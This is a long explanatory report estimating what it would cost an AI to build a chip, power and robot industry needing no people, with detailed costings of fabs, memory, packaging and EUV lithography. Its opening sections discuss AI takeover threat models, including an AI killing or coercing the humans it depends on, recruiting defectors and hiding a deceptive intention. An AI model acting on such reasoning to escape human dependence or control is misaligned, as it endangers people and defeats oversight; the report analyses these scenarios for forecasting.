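# What it would cost an AI to build its own chip, power and robot industry

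## What it would mean for an AI to own an industry that needs no people

An independent industrial base is a set of mines, factories, data centers, power stations and robots that could keep an AI running and growing without human labor or suppliers. No such base exists. Every AI system in 2026 depends on people to make its chips, maintain the buildings that house them and operate the plants that power them. If those people all stopped working, the AI systems would stop once the power failed or enough parts broke.

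The idea comes up mostly in arguments about AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control of the world from humans. Some of these arguments depend on whether an AI could do without people. That depends partly on what AIs and robots can do, and partly on money, because such an industry would be very expensive. The cost is easier to estimate, because chip factories, power plants and data centers have prices that one can add up.

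This report gives the size of data centers and power plants in gigawatts (GW). A gigawatt is one billion watts, a rate of energy flow roughly equal to the output of a large nuclear reactor. The AI industry now describes a data center by the power it draws more often than by its floor area or number of chips. Energy used over time is given in gigawatt-hours (GWh). A plant that runs at 1 GW for a whole year delivers 8,760 GWh. Money is in 2026 US dollars.

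### Self-sufficient AI

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026), a researcher at METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, describes what full independence would involve. She defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems with the physical infrastructure to keep copying themselves indefinitely, even if every human died at once. She proposed the concept as a replacement for "artificial general intelligence", a term she thinks is too vague to forecast.

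The definition of self-sufficiency includes the infrastructure, so any estimate of what self-sufficiency would cost has to include it too. Cotra explained in Planned Obsolescence, the newsletter where the essay first appeared, that an AI might have the skill to run power plants through robots while humans still did the work. If the humans then died, the AI would have no robots, and it might not be able to build them before the grid failed. Such an AI does not count as self-sufficient. Cotra is content with this because she expects companies to automate chip and power production quickly once AIs can handle it. Still, an AI can never meet the definition through intelligence alone, because the machines must already have been built.

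She separates upkeep from growth. For upkeep, the AIs would need robots to repair and eventually replace the power equipment, the chips and the buildings around them. For growth, they could start by improving their software to run more copies on the same hardware, but those gains run out. After that, they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, print chips on the wafers, and build new data centers and power plants to run the chips.

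Full self-sufficiency is a late milestone, as Cotra says. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, an interview with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, she and Lee discussed weaker milestones, based on how many people a given AI population needs and whether those people need expertise or could just follow instructions. Cotra's example was an AI population kept going by millions of robots and a thousand unskilled workers, who wear cameras on their heads and take directions from the AI through earpieces.

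Lee accepted the general picture and thought it might become possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency. He did not accept the thousand. His objection was geographical: if a resource comes from a mine in Chile, and a robot can do 99% of the work there, someone still has to be in Chile for the other 1%, and the same goes for telephone poles, crawl spaces and logging sites everywhere else. His own guess was tens of millions of people. Cotra gave the same figure for the number needed to sustain today's AI population. Neither had a count behind it, and Cotra said that what she wanted was a detailed map of the whole production chain, showing what humans do at each step. (The two are decades apart on when full self-sufficiency will arrive, largely because they disagree about robots.)

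A later essay in Planned Obsolescence grades the same thing on a scale based on output. AI reaches "adequacy" in a sector when removing every human would cut production by less than 100%. Farming has not reached it, since tractors and combines would sit idle without people. AI reaches "parity" when removing the AIs would reduce output more than removing the humans, and "supremacy" when removing the humans would raise output. Cotra applies the scale to AI production, by which she means everything from power plants to the companies that make chip-making equipment.

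Adequacy in AI production is a lower bar than self-sufficiency. Suppose the chip industry kept running at 2% of its former output with no humans in it. That would be adequate, but the industry would eventually fail if chips wore out faster than the remaining factories could replace them. A self-sufficient industrial base has to replace what wears out and still have enough output left to grow.

### Why it matters for takeover

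An AI that depends on people has a reason to keep them alive. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, makes this argument in reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky's scenario in which everyone on Earth falls dead in the same second. The AI wouldn't necessarily win in that scenario, because people run the power grid and make the grid's replacement parts. The AI's processors also last only about five to seven years, by AI Impacts' figure. Their replacements come from one of the most complicated supply chains in existence, and much of the know-how is in the heads of particular engineers. An AI that killed those engineers would eventually stop running because it couldn't replace its worn-out processors.

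AI Impacts accepts that a sufficiently clever AI might work out how to do all this for itself, but notes that the AI could not be confident of this without trying, and that a trial run of chip manufacturing is much harder to hide than a deceptive intention. The AI could also coerce or persuade the people it needs, but winning over a large, scattered workforce is harder than winning over a chosen few. The argument assumes an AI with long-term goals, since only such an AI has a reason to care about surviving.

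One reader commented that the post never considers the problem from the AI's side and so misses obvious partial fixes. The complaint has some merit. An AI could start without a working chip factory if it had power, spare parts, and good reason to think it could get one running before its processors failed. Five to seven years is a long time for restarting existing plants, if the AI can use them.

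Even if every step of the argument held, its conclusion would be only about extinction. Cotra herself thinks AIs could plausibly take over and keep control while still relying on humans for key physical work. For that kind of takeover, how many people the AI needs matters more than whether it needs any. An AI that needs ten million willing workers needs something like a functioning society. If it needs only a few hundred, Cotra told Lee, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors becomes a serious concern.

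### Owned, partly closed, closed

"Having its own industry" can mean quite different things, and the price depends enormously on which of them one has in mind.

In an **owned** base, the AI controls the final plants but buys its equipment and materials. The best current example is a human project, Terafab, a chip complex that Tesla and SpaceX are building in Texas. It is meant to make and package both logic chips (the ones that calculate) and memory on one site, but its owners will still buy the machines. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite* (2026) lists ASML of the Netherlands, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA of the United States, and Tokyo Electron of Japan among the suppliers. The manufacturing process comes from Intel. Any of these firms could hold up the project by not delivering.

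A **partly closed** base buys only raw commodities: ores, sand, natural gas, perhaps bulk metals. It makes its own chip-making machines, turbines, motors and purified chemicals. No company is close to this, though some have moved slightly toward it for a single product. Tesla's shareholder update for the third quarter of 2026, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026), mentions lithium refining in Texas, battery cells in Nevada, and the first large storage batteries made entirely with Tesla's own cells. An AI would have to do the same for thousands of products, most of them harder to make than a battery.

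An industrial base is **closed** if it buys nothing from outside itself. The only closed base that can make advanced chips is the whole world economy, which depends on human labor.

These degrees describe where supplies come from, not who does the work, and an estimate that confuses the two can go wrong. Terafab will employ at least 3,000 people, according to Evertiq's *SpaceX, Tesla to initially spend $16.8 billion on Texas chip plant* (2026), so an AI that owned it would still depend on those workers and on the people who work for its suppliers. Cotra's self-sufficient AI needs a base that is closed and has no human workers.

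### What a dollar figure refers to

Capital cost, or capex, is the one-time cost of building and equipping a facility. Running cost is the cost of operating it afterwards: electricity, spare parts, materials and staff. In the March 2026 interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, put the capital cost of 1 GW of AI data centers at roughly $50 billion. The rent given in the same interview is $10 billion to $13 billion a year per gigawatt.

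Most of the rent repays the owner's capital cost rather than covering running costs, because $50 billion spread over five years is already $10 billion a year. Adding five years of rent to the purchase price therefore counts the same building and chips twice.

Price also differs from production cost. Patel estimates that an H100, an older Nvidia AI processor, costs its owner $1.40 an hour over five years, including the chip, server, data center and upkeep. AI companies have signed contracts to rent one for $2 and even $2.40 an hour. The production cost is below $1.40, because that figure includes Nvidia's large margin.

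The gap is widest for the chips themselves. By Patel's count, 1 GW of Nvidia's Rubin processors takes about 55,000 wafers (the silicon discs on which factories print chips) made with 3-nanometer technology. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates a median price of $20,000 for such a wafer. At that price, the main logic wafers in a $50 billion data center cost $1.1 billion, about 2% of the total. The rest pays for memory, packaging, servers, cabling, cooling and the building, but a good part of it is profit margin, which an AI that made its own chips would not have to pay.

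An AI that made its own chips would also have to pay for the factory. An estimate can value the chips at market price, or at production cost with the cost of the factory added. Using production cost alone would greatly understate the cost of independence. The starting purchase should be valued at market price, since an AI with no chip factory has to get its first chips from someone who has one.

### The reference case

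Estimates of this kind are hard to compare when they cover different items, so the costings that follow all use the same fixed list.

| Line | Quantity |
|---|---|
| Data centers | 1 GW |
| Chips | One leading-edge logic fab, with matching memory and packaging plants |
| Robots | One million, and a plant that makes a million a year |
| Power | 3 GW, off the grid |
| Materials | The mines, refineries and chemical plants behind the other lines |

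One gigawatt of data centers is modest by the standards of 2026. Patel put OpenAI and Anthropic at 2 to 2.5 GW each in March, and Tom's Hardware reported in October that Elon Musk expected his companies to have 2.5 to 3 GW active by the end of the year. The 1 GW on the list is therefore half or less of what Patel had either OpenAI or Anthropic using that spring.

A fab is a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers, and "leading edge" means the most advanced process in volume production, which in 2026 is the 2-nanometer class. The list includes a whole fab because an advanced wafer goes through thousands of process steps, and even a tiny production line needs nearly every type of machine. If processors last five to seven years, replacing worn-out processors in a 1 GW stock takes only 8,000 to 11,000 of Patel's 3-nanometer wafers a year. The rest of the fab's output is available for growth.

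The memory plant has to be large too. Patel's gigawatt needs about 170,000 memory wafers and 61,000 logic wafers of all kinds, so memory is 74% of the total. The Terafab planners seem to have chosen nearly the same split. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk’s Terafab targets 1 million wafers a month after 2032* reports that memory would be about 70% of the planned output.

The robot plant is sized to match a real production line. Tesla has started making its humanoid robot, Optimus, in Fremont, California, on a line designed for up to a million a year, according to *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site ixbt.com. But Musk expects to need at least a year to reach that rate, about 20,000 a week. The same report names Chinese rare-earth magnets as a constraint on supply, one example of why the materials line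 is needed. A plant of this size could keep the fleet steady even if the average robot lasted only a year, and the fleet would grow if the robots lasted longer.

Whether a million robots are enough is much less certain. A robot that works around the clock puts in 8,760 hours a year, against about 2,000 for a human employee, so a million of them could at best replace a little over four million people. Cotra's guess for today was tens of millions of people, but that covers a far bigger AI population than 1 GW could run. Patel expected the United States alone to add about 20 GW in 2026. If 30 million people supported 20 GW, each gigawatt would need 1.5 million, which the fleet could cover if each robot were as capable as the worker it replaced. But the work does not shrink in proportion to the power supplied. Lee's mine in Chile needs someone on site whether it supplies one gigawatt or twenty.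 A million robots is probably low for a closed base and more reasonable for an owned one.

The 3 GW power estimate has three equal parts. The data centers draw 1 GW, and a million robots at roughly 1 kW each draw another. The third gigawatt, for fabs, metals and chemicals, is an assumption and the least certain number on the list. The fab share can be partly checked against a projection reported by Tom's Hardware, which comes to about 915 GWh a year for each leading-edge fab (the article mistakenly prints the unit as gigawatts), or an average of 0.1 GW over 8,760 hours. Three such plants, for logic, memory and packaging, would leave about 0.7 GW for smelting, refining and chemicals. All 3 GW has to be firm power, available at every hour whatever the weather, so a solar-powered industrial base would need a good deal more than 3 GW of panels.

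The list describes an owned base that also makes some of its own materials. It doesn't include factories for gas turbines or for lithography machines, which print the patterns on chips, and adding those factories would cost extra.

The reference case is a basis for estimating costs, not a forecast. No one has proposed building exactly this, and an AI that wanted independence might choose something smaller or more unusual. Each costing section ends with low, central and high figures in 2026 dollars, so readers can substitute their own quantities. The costs of data centers and power plants scale roughly in proportion to capacity, so half the gigawatts would cost about half as much. The fab's cost falls much less with size, and a base a tenth as large would still require paying for most of a chip factory.

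## What a chip factory costs and how much it can supply

A fab takes in blank silicon wafers, 300 millimeters across, and turns them out covered in finished chips. One machine lays down a thin film of metal, insulator or silicon, and another coats it with a light-sensitive layer. A lithography machine projects a pattern onto the coating. Other machines then etch away the unwanted parts, implant atoms that change how the silicon conducts, polish the surface flat and measure the result. A leading-edge wafer goes through this cycle so many times that it typically spends about three months in the fab. Nearly all of that time is in a clean room, because a single speck of dust can ruin a chip.

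To make AI accelerators, the processors that fill AI data centers, an AI would need a memory fab and a packaging plant as well as a logic fab. The logic fab makes the accelerator's logic dies (a die is one chip cut from a wafer), and the memory fab makes the stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that sit beside them. The packaging plant then joins the dies and stacks on a shared base with very fine wiring. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona* (2026), packaging capacity limits accelerator production more than wafer supply does.

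### Where the money goes

The best recent breakdown comes from a tax application. In November 2026 TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes advanced chips to other firms' designs, asked Texas to limit the property tax on a possible $22.6 billion plant in Brazos County. The plant would make chips with 2-nanometer or newer technology. TSMC has not committed to building the plant, and CNA's *TSMC unit seeks Texas property tax limit* notes that Arizona is still a rival site.

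People News' *台積電德州廠2031年才商轉？* sets out the budget year by year. Buildings and other real estate cost about $8.6 billion, or 38%. Machinery and equipment cost $14.02 billion, or 62%, but that figure also covers clean-room systems, power and water, so the share for wafer-processing machines alone must be lower. The published figures don't show how much lower.

TSMC would pay for the buildings from 2027 to 2029, spend $9.05 billion on equipment in 2030 alone, and start commercial production in 2031. *TSMC's $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn't make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031* (Downing, 2026) notes that the plan also includes a shop for making masks, the master patterns that lithography machines project. Many fabs buy their masks elsewhere.

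Labor is a small share of the cost. The Brazos plant would employ 2,099 people, or nearly $11 million of capital per job. *Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay by the independent researcher Gwern Branwen, quotes a 2005 study by Brown and Linden finding that labor made up less than 10% of costs in fabs using 300-millimeter wafers. Replacing the staff with robots would hardly make the chips cheaper, though it would make an AI less dependent on people.

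Construction takes more labor, though still not much for a million robots. The same essay cites Intel's estimate of 10.5 million working hours to build its Fab 42 in Arizona. A million robots could work that many hours in 10.5 hours, but construction would take longer because they couldn't all fit on the site and concrete takes time to dry.

### The price of one logic fab

Tom's Hardware estimates that a 2-nanometer fab module with a capacity of about 20,000 wafers a month costs $25 billion to $35 billion. The figure is not a TSMC price.

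Other figures are lower. *TSMC's next US chip plant could land in Sherman* (Wang, 2026) describes Texas documents in which an unidentified manufacturer proposes two fabs for $45 billion, or $22.5 billion each, almost exactly the Brazos figure. Mint's *Elon Musk says TSMC could join Terafab* gives at least $20 billion for each TSMC fab in Texas. The reports don't give these plants' capacity, so it is hard to say whether they are cheaper or just smaller.

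TSMC's $265 billion total for Arizona is a poor guide to the cost of a single fab. TSMC says current plans cover six logic fabs, two packaging plants and a research center, and that it intends to build several more fabs and packaging plants. Republic World's *Trump to Break Ground on TSMC's Arizona Expansion* counts 12 facilities in all, an average of $22 billion each, but that average mixes packaging plants with logic fabs, and older processes with newer ones. The pledge has also grown from $12 billion in 2020 to $40 billion, then $65 billion, then $265 billion, and the latest $100 billion has no timetable.

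What TSMC has already spent is better evidence. Its capital spending was $29.8 billion in 2024 and $40.9 billion in 2025, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Flags Significantly Higher Capex Over Next 3 Years* (2026). Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that in October TSMC kept its 2026 budget at $60 billion to $64 billion. It had spent $40.64 billion of that by the end of September, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. To reach even $60 billion, it would have to spend 40% more in the fourth quarter than in the third.

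With budgets like these, the largest chipmaker can pay for only two or three new leading-edge fabs a year at the prices above. The budgets cover many plants at different stages, so they don't give the price of any one fab.

### Why each generation costs more

Smaller features need more process steps and tighter control of each one, which requires more expensive machines. Transistors have also changed shape, from flat structures to upright fins and now, at 2 nanometers, to stacked sheets with the control electrode wrapped around them. Building these shapes takes extra rounds of deposition and etching. To produce the same number of wafers a month, a fab therefore needs more machines and more clean room space to hold them.

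*Slowing Moore's Law* gathers the historical prices, which are not adjusted for inflation. A fab cost about $1.5 billion in 1998, $3 billion in 2007 and $5 billion in 2010. In 2017 the head of the chipmaker GlobalFoundries estimated $10 billion to $12 billion for a 7-nanometer fab and $14 billion to $18 billion for a 5-nanometer fab. A fab now costs $25 billion, so the nominal price has doubled about every seven years since 1998.

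That is much slower than "Rock's law", an industry rule of thumb that the cost of chip-making tools doubles every four years. If fab costs had followed the rule since 1998, a fab would cost $192 billion in 2026. The rule was already failing by 2003. The essay quotes an article by Ross from that year, in which the firm VLSI Research put the cost of a fab at $2 billion, the same as in the late 1990s, while the number of wafers processed per hour had more than doubled in about a decade. Ross argued that a very expensive fab is still a good buy if its transistors are cheap enough, but that holds only if the owner can use the output.

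### Memory and packaging

At Patel's ratio of 170,000 memory wafers to 55,000 3-nanometer logic wafers, a logic fab making 20,000 wafers a month would need about 62,000 memory wafers a month to go with them.

Memory makers rarely publish a separate price for HBM capacity, since the same fabs can make ordinary memory. SK Hynix said in 2024 that it would spend more than 20 trillion won, then about $15 billion, on a new memory fab in Cheongju, South Korea, largely to meet demand for HBM. Micron has announced up to $100 billion for four memory fabs in New York State, or up to $25 billion each. A reasonable central figure is $20 billion. If a plant like the one in Cheongju could not make 62,000 wafers a month, an AI might need two, for $30 billion.

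Packaging plants cost less than fabs. SK Hynix announced a $3.87 billion plant in Indiana in 2024 to package HBM, and in 2025 the packaging company Amkor raised its planned investment in Arizona to $7 billion. TSMC's newest pledge, of $100 billion, allows a rough upper estimate. TSMC described four additional fabs, but a US official quoted in TrendForce's *TSMC Boosts Arizona Investment by US$100B, Plans 4 More Fabs* (2026) said the money might pay for three logic fabs and one packaging plant. If each logic fab costs $30 billion, $10 billion is left for packaging. This estimate depends heavily on the assumed cost of a fab, since at $25 billion each, $25 billion would be left.

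### Terafab

Terafab, the Tesla and SpaceX project in Texas, is the closest current attempt at the reference case. *Musk rejects rumors of TSMC takeover of Terafab* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Intel has reaffirmed its agreement on 14A, its upcoming manufacturing process, and that Musk wants his own companies to run the plant. Mint reports that Musk has also confirmed TSMC could take part. A fab's capital cost doesn't include the knowledge of how to run the process, and even Musk's companies are getting that knowledge from another company.

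The stated costs vary with how much of the project they cover. The figure for the first phase is $16.8 billion. In its application for a county tax break, SpaceX put the cost at $55 billion for the initial phases and up to $119 billion for the whole project, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX files for $55 billion semiconductor fab in rural Texas*.

International Business Times Australia's *10 Game-Changing Facts About Elon Musk's Terafab AI Chip Megafactory in 2026* (2026) gives an output of 100,000 wafers a month, growing later to a million, and enough chips each year for one terawatt (1,000 GW) of computing. These figures are inconsistent with each other and with the filing. If memory takes about 70% of the wafers, as the planners have indicated, a million wafers a month includes 300,000 logic wafers. Making those would take 15 modules of the size Tom's Hardware prices, which would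 cost at least $375 billion before any memory, three times the largest sum in the filing. At Patel's 55,000 logic wafers per gigawatt, a terawatt a year would take 4.6 million logic wafers a month, about 15 times what the plan provides.

The schedule is also optimistic. *Крупнейший в мире завод по производству чипов Terafab обретает формы* (2026), a report on ixbt.com, gives May or June 2027 for a first test chip from a research site in Austin and the third quarter of 2028 for volume production. Reports differ on how far the work has got. NTN24's *¿Qué es Terafab?* says construction began in October 2026, and ixbt.com describes photographs of buildings going up. But KXXV's *SpaceX TeraFab breaks ground in Grimes County as construction permits advance* says the construction window starts on December 1 and county officials are still reviewing permits.

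Either way, Terafab would go from groundbreaking to volume production in about two years. TSMC, with decades of practice, began building its first Arizona fab in April 2021 and reached volume production in the last quarter of 2024, about three and a half years later. It plans on roughly four years for Brazos County.

An AI that had lost its human suppliers would face a similar deadline. If its processors last five to seven years and a fab takes four years to build, it would have to start construction within one to three years of losing those suppliers, assuming it could get the machines for the fab.

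### How quickly one fab fills a gigawatt

One can estimate a fab's contribution by counting dies. The largest die that a standard lithography machine can print in one exposure is 26 by 33 millimeters, and about 60 of these fit on a wafer. Rubin, like several other large accelerators, uses two dies of nearly that size. The estimate assumes that 60% of the dies work and that each accelerator draws 2.5 kilowatts, including its share of the networking, cooling and ordinary processors.

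| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Good dies per wafer (60 × 60%) | 36 |
| Accelerators per wafer (36 ÷ 2) | 18 |
| Accelerators in 1 GW (1,000,000 kW ÷ 2.5 kW) | 400,000 |
| Wafers needed for 1 GW (400,000 ÷ 18) | about 22,000 |
| Months of output at 20,000 wafers a month | 1.1 |

Patel's figure of 55,000 wafers gives 2.75 months instead. The difference more likely arises because his count includes other 3-nanometer chips in the data center, such as ordinary processors and networking chips. Bad dies alone probably don't explain it, because only 24% of the dies would have to work, which is very low for a process in volume production. Patel's figure is safer for planning because it assumes less output from each wafer. Both calculations describe steady production and leave out the years of construction and the months each wafer spends in the fab. They are also based on 3-nanometer chips, so they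 apply only roughly to the 2-nanometer chips in the reference case.

By Patel's figure, the fab could fill 4.4 GW of new data centers a year. The reference case has only 1 GW, and replacing its worn-out processors takes 8,000 to 11,000 wafers a year, or 3% to 5% of what the fab can make. The robots might need more wafers than the processors do. If each of the million robots built in a year had one full-size die, they would use another 28,000. Altogether the reference case would then use about a sixth of the fab's output, so an AI that built the fab only to maintain itself would be paying for capacity it mostly didn't use.

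The AI might be able to build a smaller fab, since it would need about 3,000 wafers a month. The Terafab partners plan a research fab of about that size in Austin. A news report reposted on the industry forum SemiWiki puts its cost at around $3 billion for "maybe a few thousand wafers per month".

If "a few" means three, the research fab would cost $1 million for each wafer of monthly capacity, against $1.25 million for a full-size fab at $25 billion. The lower figure is suspicious because a small fab should cost more per wafer of capacity, since many of its machines would stand idle for much of the day. The $3 billion may leave out buildings and utilities that already exist on the site, or the capacity figure may be optimistic. If the cost is right, it would cut more than $20 billion from the reference case, so it is worth checking once the Austin fab is running. Until then, the smallest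 fab with a usable cost estimate is one that makes about 20,000 wafers a month.

### Whether an older process would be cheaper

An AI could also save money by settling for older chips. *Slowing Moore's Law* converts the 2017 estimate for a 7-nanometer fab to between $13.5 billion and $16 billion in present-day dollars, which is roughly $9 billion to $12 billion less than the $25 billion for a 2-nanometer fab. The AI could also make 7-nanometer chips without EUV lithography, which would remove one of the hardest machines from the list.

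An older process would save money on the factory, but its chips would use more electricity. TSMC has advertised power savings of roughly 25% to 30% at the same speed for each of the three steps from 7 nanometers to 5, 3 and 2. Compounded over three steps, this means a 7-nanometer chip needs about 2.4 to 2.9 times as much power for the same work. Matching 1 GW of 2-nanometer data centers would therefore take an extra 1.4 to 1.9 GW. For the older process to save money overall, the AI would have to build each extra gigawatt, including the power plant, cooling and building, for less than about $5 billion to $8 billion. It would also need more chips to do the same work, so the real threshold is even lower.

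An AI that already held an old fab could also avoid part of the building cost by converting it to a newer process, though it would still have to get the new machines. LaPedus (2026), in *TSMC Posts Results, Invests $100B More In Arizona*, cites an analyst who says TSMC is converting some of its 28-nanometer capacity in Taiwan to 3 nanometers.

### Low, central and high figures

These figures are for one logic fab with a capacity of about 20,000 wafers a month, with memory and packaging plants sized to match. They are purchase prices before any subsidy, and they include the equipment suppliers' profits.

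| Plant | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic fab | $20 billion | $25 billion | $35 billion |
| Memory fab | $15 billion | $20 billion | $30 billion |
| Packaging plant | $4 billion | $7 billion | $10 billion |
| **Total** | **$39 billion** | **$52 billion** | **$75 billion** |

The logic figures are the most reliable, since several independent plans fall between $20 billion and $25 billion. The memory figures are the least reliable, because the announcements behind them don't include a matching capacity figure. Terafab's $55 billion for its initial phases is close to the central total, but it may buy a different amount of capacity.

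## Lithography machines and the suppliers behind them

The price of a fab includes its chip-making machines, but a partly closed or closed base has to make them itself. The hardest to make is the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which only one company, ASML, produces. It prints the finest patterns on a chip using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers.

The wavelength matters because it limits how small a feature the machine can print. ASML's *Strategic report*, part of its annual report for 2025, gives the rule, known as the Rayleigh criterion:

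CD = k₁ × λ / NA

CD is the width of the smallest feature, λ is the wavelength, and NA (numerical aperture) describes how wide a cone of light the optics can gather. The factor k₁ covers everything else in the process, and 0.3 is a realistic value. A standard EUV machine has an NA of 0.33, so it can print features about 12 nanometers wide. The best machines of the older type use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nanometers and have an NA of 1.35, so they can print features 43 nanometers wide.

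### How an EUV machine works

**Making the light.** A generator fires about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second into a vacuum chamber. A carbon dioxide laser hits each droplet twice. The first pulse flattens it and the second turns it into plasma at about 200,000 degrees Celsius, which gives off EUV light. The laser and the droplet generator are the hardest parts to copy, because the laser must hit every droplet and the tin must not ruin the nearby mirror. The German company Trumpf makes the laser, and ASML makes the rest of the source.

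Air and glass both absorb EUV light, so the machine has to direct it through a vacuum with mirrors instead of lenses. A plain metal mirror would absorb the light too, so the German company Carl Zeiss SMT coats each mirror with dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, spaced so that their weak reflections add up. Even then, each mirror loses about 30% of the light. After ten mirrors and the mask, roughly 2% is left (0.7¹¹ ≈ 0.02), which is why the source has to be so powerful. Zeiss takes months to make a mirror, and nobody else makes mirrors good enough for production. ASML had lent Zeiss €1.9 billion by the end of 2025, largely so that Zeiss could expand.

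The light picks up the chip's pattern by bouncing off a mask, which is another multilayer mirror with an absorbing pattern on top. The optics then shrink the image to a quarter of its size. The hardest part of the mask to make is the blank, the coated plate before it is patterned, because one buried defect can spoil the same spot on every chip. Two Japanese companies, Hoya and AGC, dominate the supply of blanks.

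The wafer sits on a stage that moves in step with the mask while the light scans across. ASML makes the stage in-house. The stage has to place each pattern on the one below to within about a nanometer while handling a wafer every 16 seconds. In ASML's *Financial performance*, the finance chief says that at this accuracy a temperature change of a thousandth of a degree can matter a great deal.

### What ASML charges and how much it makes

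ASML sold 17 EUV machines for €4.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). That comes to €241 million ($270 million) each. ASML says in its *Earnings Call Transcript* for 2025 that its main model went from 160 to 220 wafers an hour, with a matching increase in price.

In 2025 ASML recorded sales of 48 EUV machines, four of them the newer "High NA" type, which has a numerical aperture (NA) of 0.55. The Korea Herald's *Why China’s EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade* puts ASML's annual output at about 70, close to its pace in the third quarter of 2026. ASML expects demand to exceed supply in both 2027 and 2028, so even an AI with plenty of money might have to wait for machines.

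The reference case needs only about ten EUV machines, six for the logic fab and four for the matching memory fab. This assumes each machine averages half its rated speed, because of maintenance and because fine patterns need longer exposures. It also assumes the logic fab makes 20,000 2-nanometer wafers a month with 25 EUV exposures each, and the memory fab makes 62,000 wafers a month with perhaps five each. The total is plausible, since Samsung recently ordered about 20 machines for one large plant, according to The Korea Herald.

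The six machines in the logic fab cost $1.6 billion, about 6% of the fab's central price of $25 billion. ASML, which makes them, has more than 44,000 employees and 5,100 suppliers, and it buys about 80% of its bill of materials from other companies. It spent €4.7 billion on research and development in 2025. A closed base would have to reproduce much of this to make ten machines. After that it would rarely need new ones, since about 95% of the systems ASML has sold in the past 30 years are still in use.

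Keeping old machines running also takes an industry. ASML has a program to keep the PAS 5500, a model from the early 1990s, in use until at least 2035. Some of the model's electronics are obsolete and the engineers who understood it are retiring, so ASML has had to recover lost documentation and reverse-engineer parts of its own machine.

### How long EUV took to develop

ASML told Reuters that it built its first working EUV prototype in 2001, that the first commercial chips made with the technology appeared in 2019, and that the effort cost "billions of euros". *The Silicon Leash*, an essay by the pseudonymous blogger dnhkng, gives a more precise figure of over €6 billion and 17 years. The essay argues that a superintelligent AI would depend on human chipmakers for at least a decade.

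The €6 billion is probably a lower bound, since suppliers such as Zeiss did a good deal of the development. The spending also continued after 2019. ASML's research budgets from 2019 to 2025 total €23 billion, or about $26 billion. That covers all its products, but much of it went into making EUV machines faster and more reliable.

dnhkng also compares TSMC with Samsung, which buy the same EUV machines. In 2025, by the essay's figures, more than 90% of TSMC's 3-nanometer chips worked, against about half of Samsung's. The essay attributes the gap to know-how that neither company has written down. It could also reflect differences in transistor design, since Samsung adopted a newer structure at 3 nanometers and TSMC did not. Still, an AI that got hold of ten EUV machines would have to learn to use them, and it would waste a lot of wafers in the process.

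### China's attempt to copy it

Export controls prevent China from buying EUV machines, so its attempt to build one is the best real test of how hard they are to copy. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes a prototype that a team including former ASML engineers completed in Shenzhen in early 2025. It fills almost an entire factory floor, while ASML's machine is about the size of a school bus. The prototype produces EUV light but had made no working chips by December 2025. The government wants working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 is more realistic.

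The mirrors are the main problem because the team has struggled to get optics like those from Zeiss. An institute in Changchun is developing a replacement, but it still needs a lot of work. Many other parts are also foreign. The team salvages components from older ASML machines, buys parts secondhand and uses restricted components from Nikon and Canon. About 100 recent graduates take apart lithography machines and reassemble them, with a camera filming each desk.

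In October 2026 Langdao Silex, a startup founded by Tsinghua University alumni, showed a prototype EUV light source at a trade fair in Shanghai. *Китай впервые показал прототип собственного источника EUV-излучения для передовой литографии* (2026), a report on ixbt.com, says the company claims more than 15 watts of EUV light, over 100 hours of continuous running and 90% domestic content. The company expects to need three to five years before volume production. The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's*, which relays reporting by Tom's Hardware, adds that nobody switched the prototype on at the fair and that no outsider has verified the figures.

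ASML introduced 250-watt sources in 2018 and 2019 and demonstrated a 1,000-watt source in 2025. The real gap is probably larger than these figures show, because ASML measures power after a mirror has collected the light, while Langdao appears to measure it at the plasma. Langdao's other numbers are consistent with this, since a 1,000-watt laser with the claimed efficiency of just over 2% gives about 20 watts at the plasma, before any losses.

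Also in October, the Huawei executive Richard Yu confirmed that China is developing its own EUV machine but gave no date, according to *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026).

Experts disagree about how soon China will have a working EUV machine. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in South Korea, told The Korea Herald that China could manage a one-off demonstration but was unlikely to have a machine for mass production within a decade. He noted that Nikon and Canon, which once dominated lithography, never got EUV to work. Jeff Koch, a SemiAnalysis analyst who used to work at ASML, told Reuters that it was only a matter of time, since China knows that EUV works and doesn't have to start from zero.

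China began recruiting for this effort in 2019. If its copy makes working chips in 2030, the project will have taken 11 years, compared with ASML's 18. China has had thousands of engineers, including former ASML staff, and real ASML parts to study. An AI that started only after losing its suppliers and worked at that pace would run out of working processors years before its copy was ready. It might work much faster than people, but it would still need time to polish mirrors and run tests.

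### The other machines and materials

Even a perfect copy of an EUV machine wouldn't be enough for an AI to make a chip, because several other steps also depend on a handful of companies, as the table shows.

| Machine or material | What makes it hard | Main makers |
|---|---|---|
| Deposition | Laying films a few atoms thick evenly across a whole wafer | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, ASM International |
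| Etching | Cutting deep, straight-sided holes without damaging the layers below | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials |
| Resist coating and developing | Spreading a film of even thickness with no specks in it | Tokyo Electron |
| Inspection | Finding a defect a few nanometers wide among billions of good features | KLA, Applied Materials, ASML, Hitachi High-Tech |
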